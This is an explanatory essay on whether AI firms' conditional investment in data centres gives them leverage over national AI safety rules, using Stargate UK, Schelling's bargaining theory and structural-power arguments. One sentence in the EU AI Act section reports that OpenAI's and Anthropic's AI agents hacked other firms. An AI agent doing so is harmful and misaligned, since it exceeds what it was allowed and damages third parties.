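# How AI firms' conditional investment in data centres gives them leverage over national safety regulation

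## What AI firms build, what governments want from it, and what safety rules require

AI models run on specialised chips housed in data centres, some of which draw as much electricity as a city. A handful of companies, most of them American, decide where to build these centres. Many governments want them, and some of those governments are also writing AI safety requirements, which are duties on those who build or supply AI models, intended to prevent serious harm. A firm can link the two through conditional investment, which means saying it will build, expand, pause or withdraw depending on what a government does. Sometimes the government then weakens, delays or drops a requirement, and sometimes it keeps the requirement and gets the data centre anyway. The outcome depends largely on who pays for the data centre, what the host gets out of it, and what the rule would make the firm do.

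### Compute and the firms behind a data centre

Compute is the processing capacity that firms use to train AI models and run them for users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and contain chips specialised for AI. The definition leaves out the firm that uses the chips, which is often a different company.

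Several firms are usually involved in building a data centre, though news reports tend to mention only "an AI company". An AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the models. A cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, rents out compute from data centres that it owns or leases. A builder puts up the shell with its power and cooling, and may keep the building and rent it out. A chip supplier, most often Nvidia, sells the hardware. Lenders are also involved, and Chen points out in *The Big AI State*, a policy brief on American industrial policy, that they take the chips as collateral even though the resale value of chips fluctuates.

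One firm can play several of these roles. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists SpaceXAI, its rival Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as the site's users. Stargate, a $500 billion private venture for up to 20 American data centres, brings together OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and two investors, SoftBank and MGX.

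The division of labour matters because safety duties fall mainly on the developer, while the decision to build often belongs to another company. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and presumably much of that was rent. A developer that rents from Amazon can move its business to another country, but it cannot cancel Amazon's building project. It may still have some influence over construction, because a lender may want a developer to sign a long lease before releasing any money.

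### How much the firms are building

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch bases these estimates on satellite images, permits, company disclosures and, where it knows them, chip counts. It expects about four in five estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong, though their rough size is not in doubt. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should be larger still, reaching about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. All five of the largest planned sites are in the United States, and other countries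 are competing for the rest.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added worldwide by chip sales each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, it doubles every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The European Union took slightly longer than that to start enforcing its AI Act's rules on general-purpose models after publishing the Act in July 2024.

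The money comes from very few firms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the planned 2026 capital spending of five of them at up to $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which includes xAI, up to $88 billion. These totals cover whole companies, so they include spending on things other than data centres. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the total without SpaceX above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

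Two details suggest that the firms' money and choice of location are limited. In the third quarter, four of the five, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its investment plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A firm facing such delays badly wants sites it can switch on soon, so a host that can offer one has bargaining power.

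### What a host gains and what it gives

The most visible gain for the host is construction work. Once finished, a data centre permanently employs few technicians, electricians and guards relative to its cost. The host can also tax the property and equipment, although many hosts waive part of that tax to attract the project.

Data centre investment can add a lot to national growth, at least during construction. Chen cites an estimate that the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information processing. The estimate probably overstates the effect, because some of the money and labour would have been used elsewhere. It also describes a country that is home to the main cloud companies, developers and chip designers. Colossus 2 has cost an estimated $35.8 billion so far, and a large part of such a sum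 pays for chips, so a host country that imports them keeps much less of the money than the total suggests.

Governments also want compute on their own territory, both for their researchers and companies to use and so that no foreign government can cut them off. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, remark that much domestic AI policy aims to secure a fair share of AI's benefits, partly through access to compute, and that many governments find this more pressing than the risks. But a foreign-owned data centre does not guarantee local access, because its owner can sell the capacity to customers anywhere unless the deal reserves some of it for local users.

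Hosts mostly provide electricity and the wires to carry it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) collects official figures from several hosts. In Ireland, data centres' share of national electricity use rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024, and the energy regulator projects that contracts already signed could bring it to 31 percent by 2034. The regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand. In West London, a cluster of data centres took up so much of the local grid's capacity that, from 2022 on, some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Population growth also contributed to the delays.

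Accounts differ on who pays for the new power lines. Chen writes that households, rather than data centre operators, face disproportionate increases in their bills. A study for Virginia's legislature, which Marciniak summarises, found that data centres were paying their full cost of service under existing rates. But it also estimated that the power plants and lines needed for future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs.

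Data centres also need water and land. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in Santiago because the assessment had left out the effect of climate change on the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and announced a new one with air cooling. In the United States, the federal government has offered public land to data centre developers and told its agencies to exempt more of these projects from environmental review.

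### What safety rules contain

Schwab and colleagues divide the regulation of general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks) into four areas. Risk assessment means working out what serious harm a model could cause. Evaluation means testing what the model can do, or checking what its developer says about it. Incident reporting means telling an authority when serious harm has occurred. Prohibitions ban certain uses, capabilities or results.

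Their study, from August 2026, covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, among them Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. It includes only jurisdictions without a frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills. They worked only from the original texts and used AI models to help extract the passages. They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. When a complete search found nothing in one of the four areas, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

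Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Britain's twelve are in statutes on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The counts are a poor guide to strictness, because the researchers made one record for each section of a legal text, so a country that writes more gets a higher count. They also based their categories partly on EU law, which they acknowledge makes the EU look better. Neither problem changes the main result much, because advisory provisions far outnumber binding ones.

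The gap is widest for evaluation, where six of 136 provisions on testing and checking are binding. The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the body of the paper counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a duty. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation gives that article the heading "Support for verification and certification", which sounds more like help for firms that want a certificate, and has a separate Article 32 for the safety obligation. So the abstract is probably right about testing.

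A South Korean law in force since 22 January 2026 binds developers in another way. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), operators of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations may have to carry out a risk management plan and report the results to the science ministry. Schwab and colleagues add that the model must be state of the art and meet a severity test, so the rule covers few models.

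Most of these places have no binding duty on developers that an investor could ask the government to repeal, and a firm that does not want one needs only for a bill to stay in committee. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all had bills with mandatory duties for developers, and none had passed by the end of July 2026. The lack of progress is not in itself evidence of pressure from investors. Two Chilean experts whom the researchers consulted expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. One recalled that universities, companies and civil society had all opposed it at the hearings, and both noted that the government that took office in March 2026 had not backed it.

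### The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU has the most demanding rules in the study. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines, models that generate language count as general-purpose if their training used more than 10²³ operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

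Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can try to rebut the presumption. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, but may do the testing themselves. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice gives more detail and covers risks such as loss of control over a model and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it binds only the firms that signed it.

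The AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, and lawyers were disputing whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

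The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission. It did not change when enforcement begins against providers of general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers above a revenue threshold. They must publish and follow their own framework for handling catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. Schwab and colleagues still listed it as binding in August 2026, but Chen describes the Trump administration's efforts to block state regulation of AI in general.

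### Rules that are not safety rules

Most of what a host government negotiates with the builder of a data centre is unrelated to these safety duties. Ireland's demand for matching power generation is an energy rule, and the Chilean judgment concerned water. Tax breaks and building permits are also separate from safety. Copyright is easier to confuse with safety because the EU put its copyright duty in the same chapter as its rules on dangerous models. A developer that objects to the chapter may care mainly about its training data.

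A government can therefore help a firm a great deal, for example with a faster grid connection or a lower tax bill, without changing any safety requirement. Similarly, a firm that blames "regulation" for a paused project may be referring to the price of electricity rather than to safety rules. A firm can sometimes get a turbine permit sooner by building in another state, because the permit depends on where the turbine stands. The owner of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to power it quickly, and Epoch suggests this may have been to get approval sooner. Moving equipment usually doesn't remove a duty to test a model, because that duty depends on where the developer sells the model.

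## Conditional investment: telling a threat from a promise, a forecast and an excuse

An investment counts as conditional only if the firm tells the government, in public or in private, that the project depends on what the government does. If the firm quietly picks another country because it dislikes the rules, it has made an ordinary choice of location. If it argues against a bill without mentioning its investments, it is lobbying. If it says it will stop selling its service in a country, that is a separate matter, because it would be withholding a product rather than a data centre.

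A firm can make its investment conditional on almost any government decision, including decisions on tax rates, grid connections, copyright exemptions and safety requirements. The firm may not mean what it says, so ministers considering dropping a rule need to know what it would do in either case.

### What the firm would otherwise do

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) reserved the word "threat" for cases where the speaker says he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do" if the other side fails to comply. He suggested "warning" for cases where the speaker would clearly want to carry out the action. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

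A warning about investment amounts to a forecast that the firm won't build a project because the rule makes it unprofitable. A firm makes an excuse, which falls outside Schelling's pair, when it blames the rule for a project that was failing anyway.

Suppose a data centre would earn a firm £300 million more than its next-best project, and a rule would take away £100 million of that. The firm would still be £200 million better off building, so if it says it will cancel, it is making a threat. If the rule took away £400 million, the same words would be a forecast. If the project would do worse than the alternative with no rule at all, they would be an excuse. (The example assumes that the firm escapes the rule by building elsewhere, which is often untrue of safety requirements.)

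| The firm's statement is | If the rule stays, the firm would | If the rule goes, the firm would | By dropping the rule, the government gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| a threat | build, unless it has bound itself not to | build | a project it could probably have had anyway |
| a forecast | not build | build | the project |
| an excuse | not build | not build | nothing |

A promise is about what the firm will do if it gets its way. Schelling tentatively defined it as a commitment that the other side can enforce or release as it chooses. An investment contract with the government would meet that definition, unlike a press release.

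One of his numerical examples, applied here to data centres, shows why this matters. Suppose a government values the outcome at 5 if the firm builds and the rule stays, 4 if the firm builds and the rule goes, 1 if the firm does not build and the rule stays, and 0 if the firm does not build and the rule goes. The firm's values, in the same order, are 2, 4, 1 and 5, so it does best when the rule goes and it does not build. Without a threat, the firm builds under the rule, because it prefers 2 to 1. Now suppose the firm threatens not to build unless the rule goes, and the government believes it. The government still keeps the rule, because it expects that the firm would not build even if the rule went, leaving the government with 0 instead of 1. The threat works only if the firm can also commit itself to building once the rule goes. The government then has a choice between 4 and 1, so it drops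 the rule.

A firm that cannot or will not commit to building has little leverage over a government that thinks the matter through, but ministers who badly want an announcement may settle for less than a commitment.

A threat, a promise, a forecast and an excuse can all use the same words. "We will build when the rules are right" could come from a firm that would build under the current rules, from one for which the rule makes the project unprofitable, or from one that has run out of money. These statements differ in what the firm would do in circumstances that have not arisen, which the government cannot observe. Firms also have reasons to blur the difference. A threat sounds less hostile when phrased as a forecast, and blaming a regulator is more comfortable than telling shareholders that the original plan was too ambitious.

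### The capital strike

In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* (2018), Young, Banerjee and Schwartz use the term "capital strike" for a refusal to invest that serves as pressure on a government. YES! Magazine's *The Secret to Corporate Power*, an excerpt from their 2020 book, distinguishes this from an ordinary fall in investment. A carmaker that lays off workers is on strike if it demands a change of policy and promises to invest again once it gets one, but not if it lays them off because few people want its cars. Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* (2017) adds that a credible threat can be enough, even if no investment is withdrawn.

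Young and colleagues argue that businesses can use a fall in investment to bargain for concessions even when market forces caused most of the initial fall, as in the crash of 2008. A capital strike can therefore begin as a threat, a forecast or an excuse. In any capital strike the firm is bargaining, but a concession may not bring the money back.

Their evidence comes from Barack Obama's presidency, which began in 2009 with what they consider a clear mandate to regulate the banks severely. But limits on bank size, higher capital ratios and stricter "risk retention" (making lenders keep a share of the loans they sell on) were either left out of the 2010 reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, or weakened when regulators implemented it. Meanwhile, corporations held trillions of dollars that they did not invest. According to Jacobin's *How Capital Strikes Yanked Barack Obama's Presidency to the Right*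 (2020), 17 percent of workers were unemployed or underemployed in November 2010, and almost 15 percent still were in January 2013. The administration spent much of its time trying to persuade business leaders to invest again.

The book excerpt describes how this could have affected the banking law. Warnings about disinvestment, together with campaign donations, led Obama to appoint officials friendly to the banks. Those officials gave lobbyists access to the drafting and took weak investment as a sign that the government needed to do more for business confidence. After the law passed, the banks spent more on lobbying than before and sued the regulators repeatedly.

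This is plausible, but it makes the effect of the capital strike hard to isolate. Donations, lobbying and lawsuits might have weakened the law by themselves. Banks and companies also had ordinary reasons to hold cash after the crash, such as weak balance sheets and a shortage of safe borrowers.

Business did not get everything it wanted, either. Fortune's *The inside story of how big business lost Washington* (2015) reports that the Business Roundtable, a group of 203 chief executives, had won none of its four main requests, which were a new tax code, new trade agreements, a long-term plan for the federal debt and immigration reform. All four required Congress to pass something new, whereas the banks mostly wanted to weaken a law that was already coming. Perhaps withholding investment works better for weakening a rule than for winning new legislation. The Obama years are weak evidence for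 this, but if it is right, it is bad news for AI safety bills, which firms mostly want to weaken or stop.

### How to test a firm's statement

The first thing to check is which condition the firm names. A firm that wants a particular rule changed has good reason to name it. When Apple's chief executive said that $181 billion held overseas would not come back "until there's a fair rate" of tax, Congress at least knew what to change. If a firm complains about "regulation" in general, lawmakers can't tell which rule it wants changed. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives an example from 1950, when the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid said it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The plan was not convincing because the agency had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added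 or subtracted anything. Similarly, if an investor promises to build when conditions are "right", nobody can check whether it has kept its word.

The government also has to control the condition. It can amend a copyright bill or subsidise electricity, but it can't do much about a worldwide shortage of chips. If that shortage is delaying the project, a concession on something else won't help.

It is harder to establish whether the firm would build if it got its way. Signed leases, planning applications, equipment orders and a reserved grid connection all suggest that it would. A contract that takes effect when the rule changes would be better evidence, since it would make the promise enforceable. A firm with an honest forecast can also disclose audited accounts to support it because, as Schelling observed, it is easier to prove something true than something false. Firms have commercial reasons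 for keeping their costs private, so a refusal does not prove that they are bluffing.

The credibility of a threat also depends on what the firm would lose by carrying it out. If it would lose a lot, the government should ask why the firm would go through with it. One possible reason is to protect its reputation. Schelling gives the example of a union negotiating with many employers, which can hold out against one because giving way would weaken its position with the others. An AI developer negotiating with a dozen governments is in a similar position. If the firm would lose almost nothing, it can easily carry out the threat, but the project may not have been worth much to it or may hardly have started.

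Finally, a rule already in force when the firm announced its project cannot, on its own, explain why the firm later paused it. Something else must have changed, such as the firm's finances, its suppliers, the market or its expectations about policy.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, to coincide with the American president's state visit. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) names two partners, the chip supplier Nvidia and the British data centre builder Nscale. The project was to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain for customers that care about jurisdiction, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" (taking capacity that another company supplies) of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time.

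This committed OpenAI to very little. The company had also signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in July 2025, but neither document obliged it to take any chips, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* notes that OpenAI was careful to label its commitments "non-binding". In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government's memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contained specific, measurable deliverables. The government replied that the memoranda were there "to support industry cooperation" and referred the questioner to the published texts (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

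Little had been built either. The only site the partners named, Cobalt Park in north-east England, had about 35 megawatts of data centre capacity, compared with roughly 1,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. When OpenAI paused the project, Computer Weekly found no planning applications for more capacity there and no construction under way. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* put a sum in its headline, but OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned one. TechRadar also recalled a *Guardian* investigation into a supercomputer that Nscale was supposed to open in 2026 in Loughton, Essex, on a site that was still a scaffolding yard.

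Politico reported the pause on 8 April 2026, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would continue to explore the project and would move forward "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. Knobloch reports in *High energy costs and regulations* that it also wanted to keep negotiating with the government. That makes Stargate UK a conditional investment, and arguably a small capital strike, since OpenAI held back its money, named areas of policy and offered to return.

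OpenAI did not specify in its statement which regulation it meant. Computer Weekly and The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) both link the statement to copyright. The government originally planned to exempt AI training from copyright, but creative industries objected, led by Elton John and Dua Lipa. In late March 2026, ministers adopted a holding position that barred open access to copyrighted works for training.

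The regulation reported as the obstacle was therefore not a frontier safety law, which Britain did not have. The prime minister had said in 2024 that Labour favoured narrow legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but the technology news site DIGIT noted after the pause that no standalone law had followed. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, responded to the pause by calling for more legislation, telling Computer Weekly that an AI bill would give investors the clarity they lacked.

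Even copyright explains the pause poorly. OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run its models, and a rule about training data matters much more to a site that trains them. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because firms face similar copyright issues elsewhere in Europe. That comparison is weaker if OpenAI's alternative site was in the United States, as it may well have been. OpenAI might also have wanted the copyright exemption regardless of the data centre and found the pause useful in bargaining for it.

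British electricity prices are among the highest in Europe, but they already were when OpenAI announced the project. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament on 21 April that energy pricing had not changed since the government announced the growth zone around Cobalt Park (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Zones*, 2026). The zones were also due to get help with energy costs from 2027, according to the business site Verdict. Of the two conditions OpenAI named, only regulation had clearly changed, and it did so just before the pause.

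OpenAI's own circumstances had changed too. Bloomberg Law reports that the company was reining in its spending before a stock market listing. In March it had also reorganised its Stargate team to rent more servers from large cloud companies instead of building its own data centres, according to Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’*. The move to renting is a weaker explanation for the UK pause than it seems, because OpenAI was never going to own the British capacity. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, told Computer Weekly that energy and copyright were real concerns but "unlikely to be the whole story". He thought the listing had made OpenAI more cautious, and that the company might also be pressing ministers for clearer support.

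McCluggage is probably right. OpenAI lost little by pausing, since it had nothing under construction and could keep selling to British users. Britain was one of its top five markets for paid subscriptions, and the company also expanded its research presence in London. This makes the pause credible but the promise to return much less so. OpenAI seems mostly to have postponed the project for its own reasons and attached a policy demand. A copyright exemption might still have changed the decision, and the timing alone is not enough to separate its effect from that of the listing.

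A later *Guardian* report gives further reason for doubt. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report's finding that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. Nscale may have done the groundwork, but if nobody from OpenAI had seen the site, it is hard to believe that the company had closely calculated what British rules would cost it there. OpenAI had still not resumed the project in July 2026.

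Ministers reacted calmly in public. Michael Shanks, an energy minister, said the government was working on "the right conditions for investment", which was close to OpenAI's wording. He also mentioned the government's AI Energy Council (Parallel Parliament, *Electricity*, 2026). Narayan said on 28 April that investment decisions "are a matter for private companies" (Parallel Parliament). The next day Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, cited OpenAI's large new London office as evidence that Britain remained attractive (Parallel Parliament, *Capital Investment*, 2026).

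The case shows how easily a firm can link an investment to a policy it dislikes. It is not evidence that safety requirements drive data centres away, because no such requirement was involved. It also can't show whether Britain would have kept a safety requirement under pressure, because it had none. The pause may have made ministers warier of introducing one, but they had already gone almost two years without doing so.

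### Microsoft's exit from Loughton

Nscale lost another large customer six months later, in October 2026, when Microsoft pulled out of the Nscale data centre in Loughton, Essex. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reports that Microsoft was to be the anchor tenant, the main customer whose rent makes a building worth financing. Verdict had reported in the spring that a Microsoft and Nscale project in Essex had slipped from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027, partly because it was waiting for newer Nvidia chips. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes Microsoft's exit to the wait for power.

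By the same tests, this looks instead like an ordinary withdrawal, or at most a forecast that came true. The obstacle was specific, and the government has some control over it through planning and grid policy. The project had a tenant, but its opening date had already slipped, and the *Guardian* had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was meant to stand. A further delay over power was enough to explain the exit without any dispute over AI rules.

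About three weeks before the news of Microsoft's exit, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the planned Loughton machine might not get enough electricity this decade. If the grid is what delays projects, a government that drops a safety requirement to attract them will still have to wait for enough power.

The government has kept its ambitions for data centres. In November 2026 the growth minister said that they would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Jackson Chen, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, Engadget, 2026). The official target is 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity by 2030, which Computer Weekly considered out of reach unless operators sped up. Several growth zone sites, including Culham in Oxfordshire and those in North Wales, had no private investor in the spring. A minister weighing a safety requirement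 against an announced data centre should therefore discount the announcement heavily, at least until someone has signed a lease and secured the power.

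## Structural power: the argument that governments must heed investors

When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Britain still lacked the frontier AI law that Labour had favoured. Ministers may have had other priorities, or wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. They may also have feared that a law would deter investors, in which case the firms had influence without having to threaten anyone.

Political scientists call this structural power. Firms have it because governments depend on private investment decisions, whether or not the firms lobby. Instrumental power comes from deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations, advertising and access to officials. (The international relations scholar Susan Strange used "structural power" in another and much wider sense, for the ability to shape the frameworks of security, production, finance and knowledge within which states and firms deal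 with each other.)

### The argument in six steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the argument in his book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and again in an article, "The Market as Prison" (1982). The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion in a 1977 essay, which Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* reprints with an epilogue from 2020. Block was writing as a Marxist and Lindblom was not, but the core of the argument is the same. Applied to a single rule, it runs as follows:

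1. The government needs investment.
2. Private firms decide whether to invest.
3. The rule would reduce investment.
4. Officials expect that it would.
5. Officials also expect to take the blame for the loss.
6. So they avoid the rule.

Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this with the minimum wage. A government could double it overnight, which would please some voters, but no party does so because unemployment and capital flight (owners moving their money elsewhere) would follow. A government cannot order people to invest or hire, so it has to give them reasons to. Lindblom concluded that no market society can be fully democratic, although he also thought that no democratic nation state had ever arisen without a market.

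Block gives two reasons why officials depend on investment whatever their politics. When economic activity falls, the government collects less tax and finds it harder to borrow. It also loses popularity as unemployment rises, and may lose office. Private investors largely determine the level of economic activity, so together they hold a veto over policy.

Firms do not have to coordinate to use structural power. Each firm judges for itself whether the country is stable, whether taxes are likely to rise and whether officials will interfere with its business. Block calls the sum of these judgements "business confidence". If a new policy alarms enough firms, each cuts its own investment to protect its profits, and the economy slows down without anyone planning it. Scholars call this feature "automaticity", meaning that investors influence the government without voicing a threat. Officials who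 have learned to expect the slowdown avoid policies that would cause it, so an outsider may see no conflict.

Block traces how the same process could bring down a reforming government, with Salvador Allende's Chile as one of his models. A left-wing party wins an election, and currency traders who expect inflation sell the country's money. The government can reassure them by promising orthodox policies, or it can press on and face rising prices and capital flight. If it responds by controlling prices, imports and currency exchange, domestic firms also become frightened and stop investing. Shortages and unemployment follow, and the government loses its majority or falls to a coup. Block accepts that business people sometimes conspire against such governments, but he considers the conspiracies unnecessary. He takes a similar view of lobbying and donations, which he compares to icing on a cake.

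Block also describes business confidence as short-sighted. Firms respond to their own expected profits, so confidence can fall even when a reform would benefit business as a whole. For the same reason, AI developers could oppose a safety requirement that would spare the industry the aftermath of a serious accident.

Two features of the argument affect how to test it. First, officials act on what they expect, so they may avoid a rule that would not have reduced investment. Whether the rule would reduce investment determines whether they were right to avoid it. Second, the conclusion does not necessarily follow, because officials might expect to lose investment and be blamed for it, and still think the rule worth having.

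### When investors lose their veto

Governments need private investment more at some times than at others. Block thought that investors' veto fails in major wars, serious depressions and postwar reconstruction. In war, the government controls international flows of money, military orders keep factories busy, and a firm that disrupts the economy looks unpatriotic. In a depression, investment is already so low that governments have little reason to fear losing more, while voters demand action.

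Block's epilogue gives the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in 1933. Roosevelt chose a friend and neighbour, Henry Morgenthau, to run a Treasury that financiers normally dominated, and took the United States off the gold standard. Block writes that leaving gold would ordinarily have caused massive capital flight, but the owners of capital did not want to move it to less stable countries. This reason is separate from the depth of the slump, and it is more useful for judging data centre projects because even a government that badly needs investment can regulate investors who have nowhere better to go.

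Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, tested the argument with data on investment and taxation in 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984. If governments depend on investors, they should cut taxes when business investment is low. Swank found that low investment was associated with lower corporate tax burdens, especially during economic crises, when it also led to cuts in personal income tax. But the responses were fairly small and varied with political context. Swank concluded that governments have choices, and that some may cut corporate taxes as part of a package that also serves their core voters.

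The stronger response in crises is hard to reconcile with Block, who expected the investors' veto to weaken in a depression. Both could be right if officials defer to investors more in an ordinary slump but less in a catastrophic one, and the slumps between 1965 and 1984 were far milder than that of the 1930s. The Obama years fit Block's argument less well, since the banks weakened much of the new financial law during the worst slump since the 1930s.

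Swank's method also detects only governments that react after investment has fallen. If a government never proposes a tax because it expects investors to leave, neither the tax nor the investment changes, so the method misses the investors' influence. The results could also overstate investors' power, because governments often cut taxes in a slump to revive demand, whatever investors want. The small effects are therefore good evidence against the idea that investors dictate tax policy, but much weaker evidence about which taxes governments never consider.

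### Whether a rule has to reduce investment

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to examine the theory that governments cannot take much from the owners of capital without losing investment. They found that, with suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continual private investment, and therefore called the theory false "in a static sense".

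The result depends on what the government taxes. In later work, the two authors refer to taxes on "uninvested profits", the money that owners take out of a business. Suppose a government taxes this money at a rate *t* and doesn't tax reinvested profit. An owner with £100 of profit can take it out now and keep £100 × (1 − *t*). Or the owner can invest it at a return *r*, take it out next year and keep £100 × (1 + *r*) × (1 − *t*). Dividing the second amount by the first gives 1 + *r*, whatever the tax rate. The tax leaves owners with less to spend, but it does not make investing less attractive compared with spending now. The government can therefore give the revenue to wage earners while investment continues.

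The calculation changes if owners expect the rate to rise. Suppose the return is 10 percent and the tax rate is 20 percent this year but will be 40 percent next year. An owner who takes the £100 out now keeps £80. An owner who invests it has £110 next year but keeps only £66, so it is better not to invest. Once the rate has settled at 40 percent, the owner can keep £60 now or £66 later, so investing is again the better choice.

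Przeworski and Wallerstein also conclude that the state may be structurally dependent "in a dynamic sense", because policies that do not reduce investment once they are in place do reduce it while investors are expecting them. Howitt and Sinn (1989), in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation*, found a related problem with consumption-type taxes, which economists often favour because they leave investment alone. When people foresee changes in tax rates, such a tax can distort the economy more than an income tax does.

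Owners' ability to invest abroad does not necessarily overturn the static result. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that capital mobility tightens the constraint on governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. As long as taxes are stable and of the right type, a government can collect substantial sums without affecting private investment. They concluded that greater mobility did not convincingly explain the fall in tax rates over the previous fifteen years. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital*, a working paper on international taxation, goes further, arguing that scholars see capital mobility and tax competition where theory and evidence give little reason to expect much of either.

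All this undermines the premise that a rule which costs investors money must reduce investment. But the argument depends on the government having the right tax available and persuading investors that it will not raise the rate again. Investors planning for twenty years know that a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise.

The results also apply only partly to AI safety, because a safety requirement is not a tax on money that owners take out. The cost of testing every new model would reduce a developer's return on making models, and a high enough cost would also reduce demand for compute. Testing probably costs little compared with training a frontier model, but confirming this would take evidence that the tax model doesn't provide.

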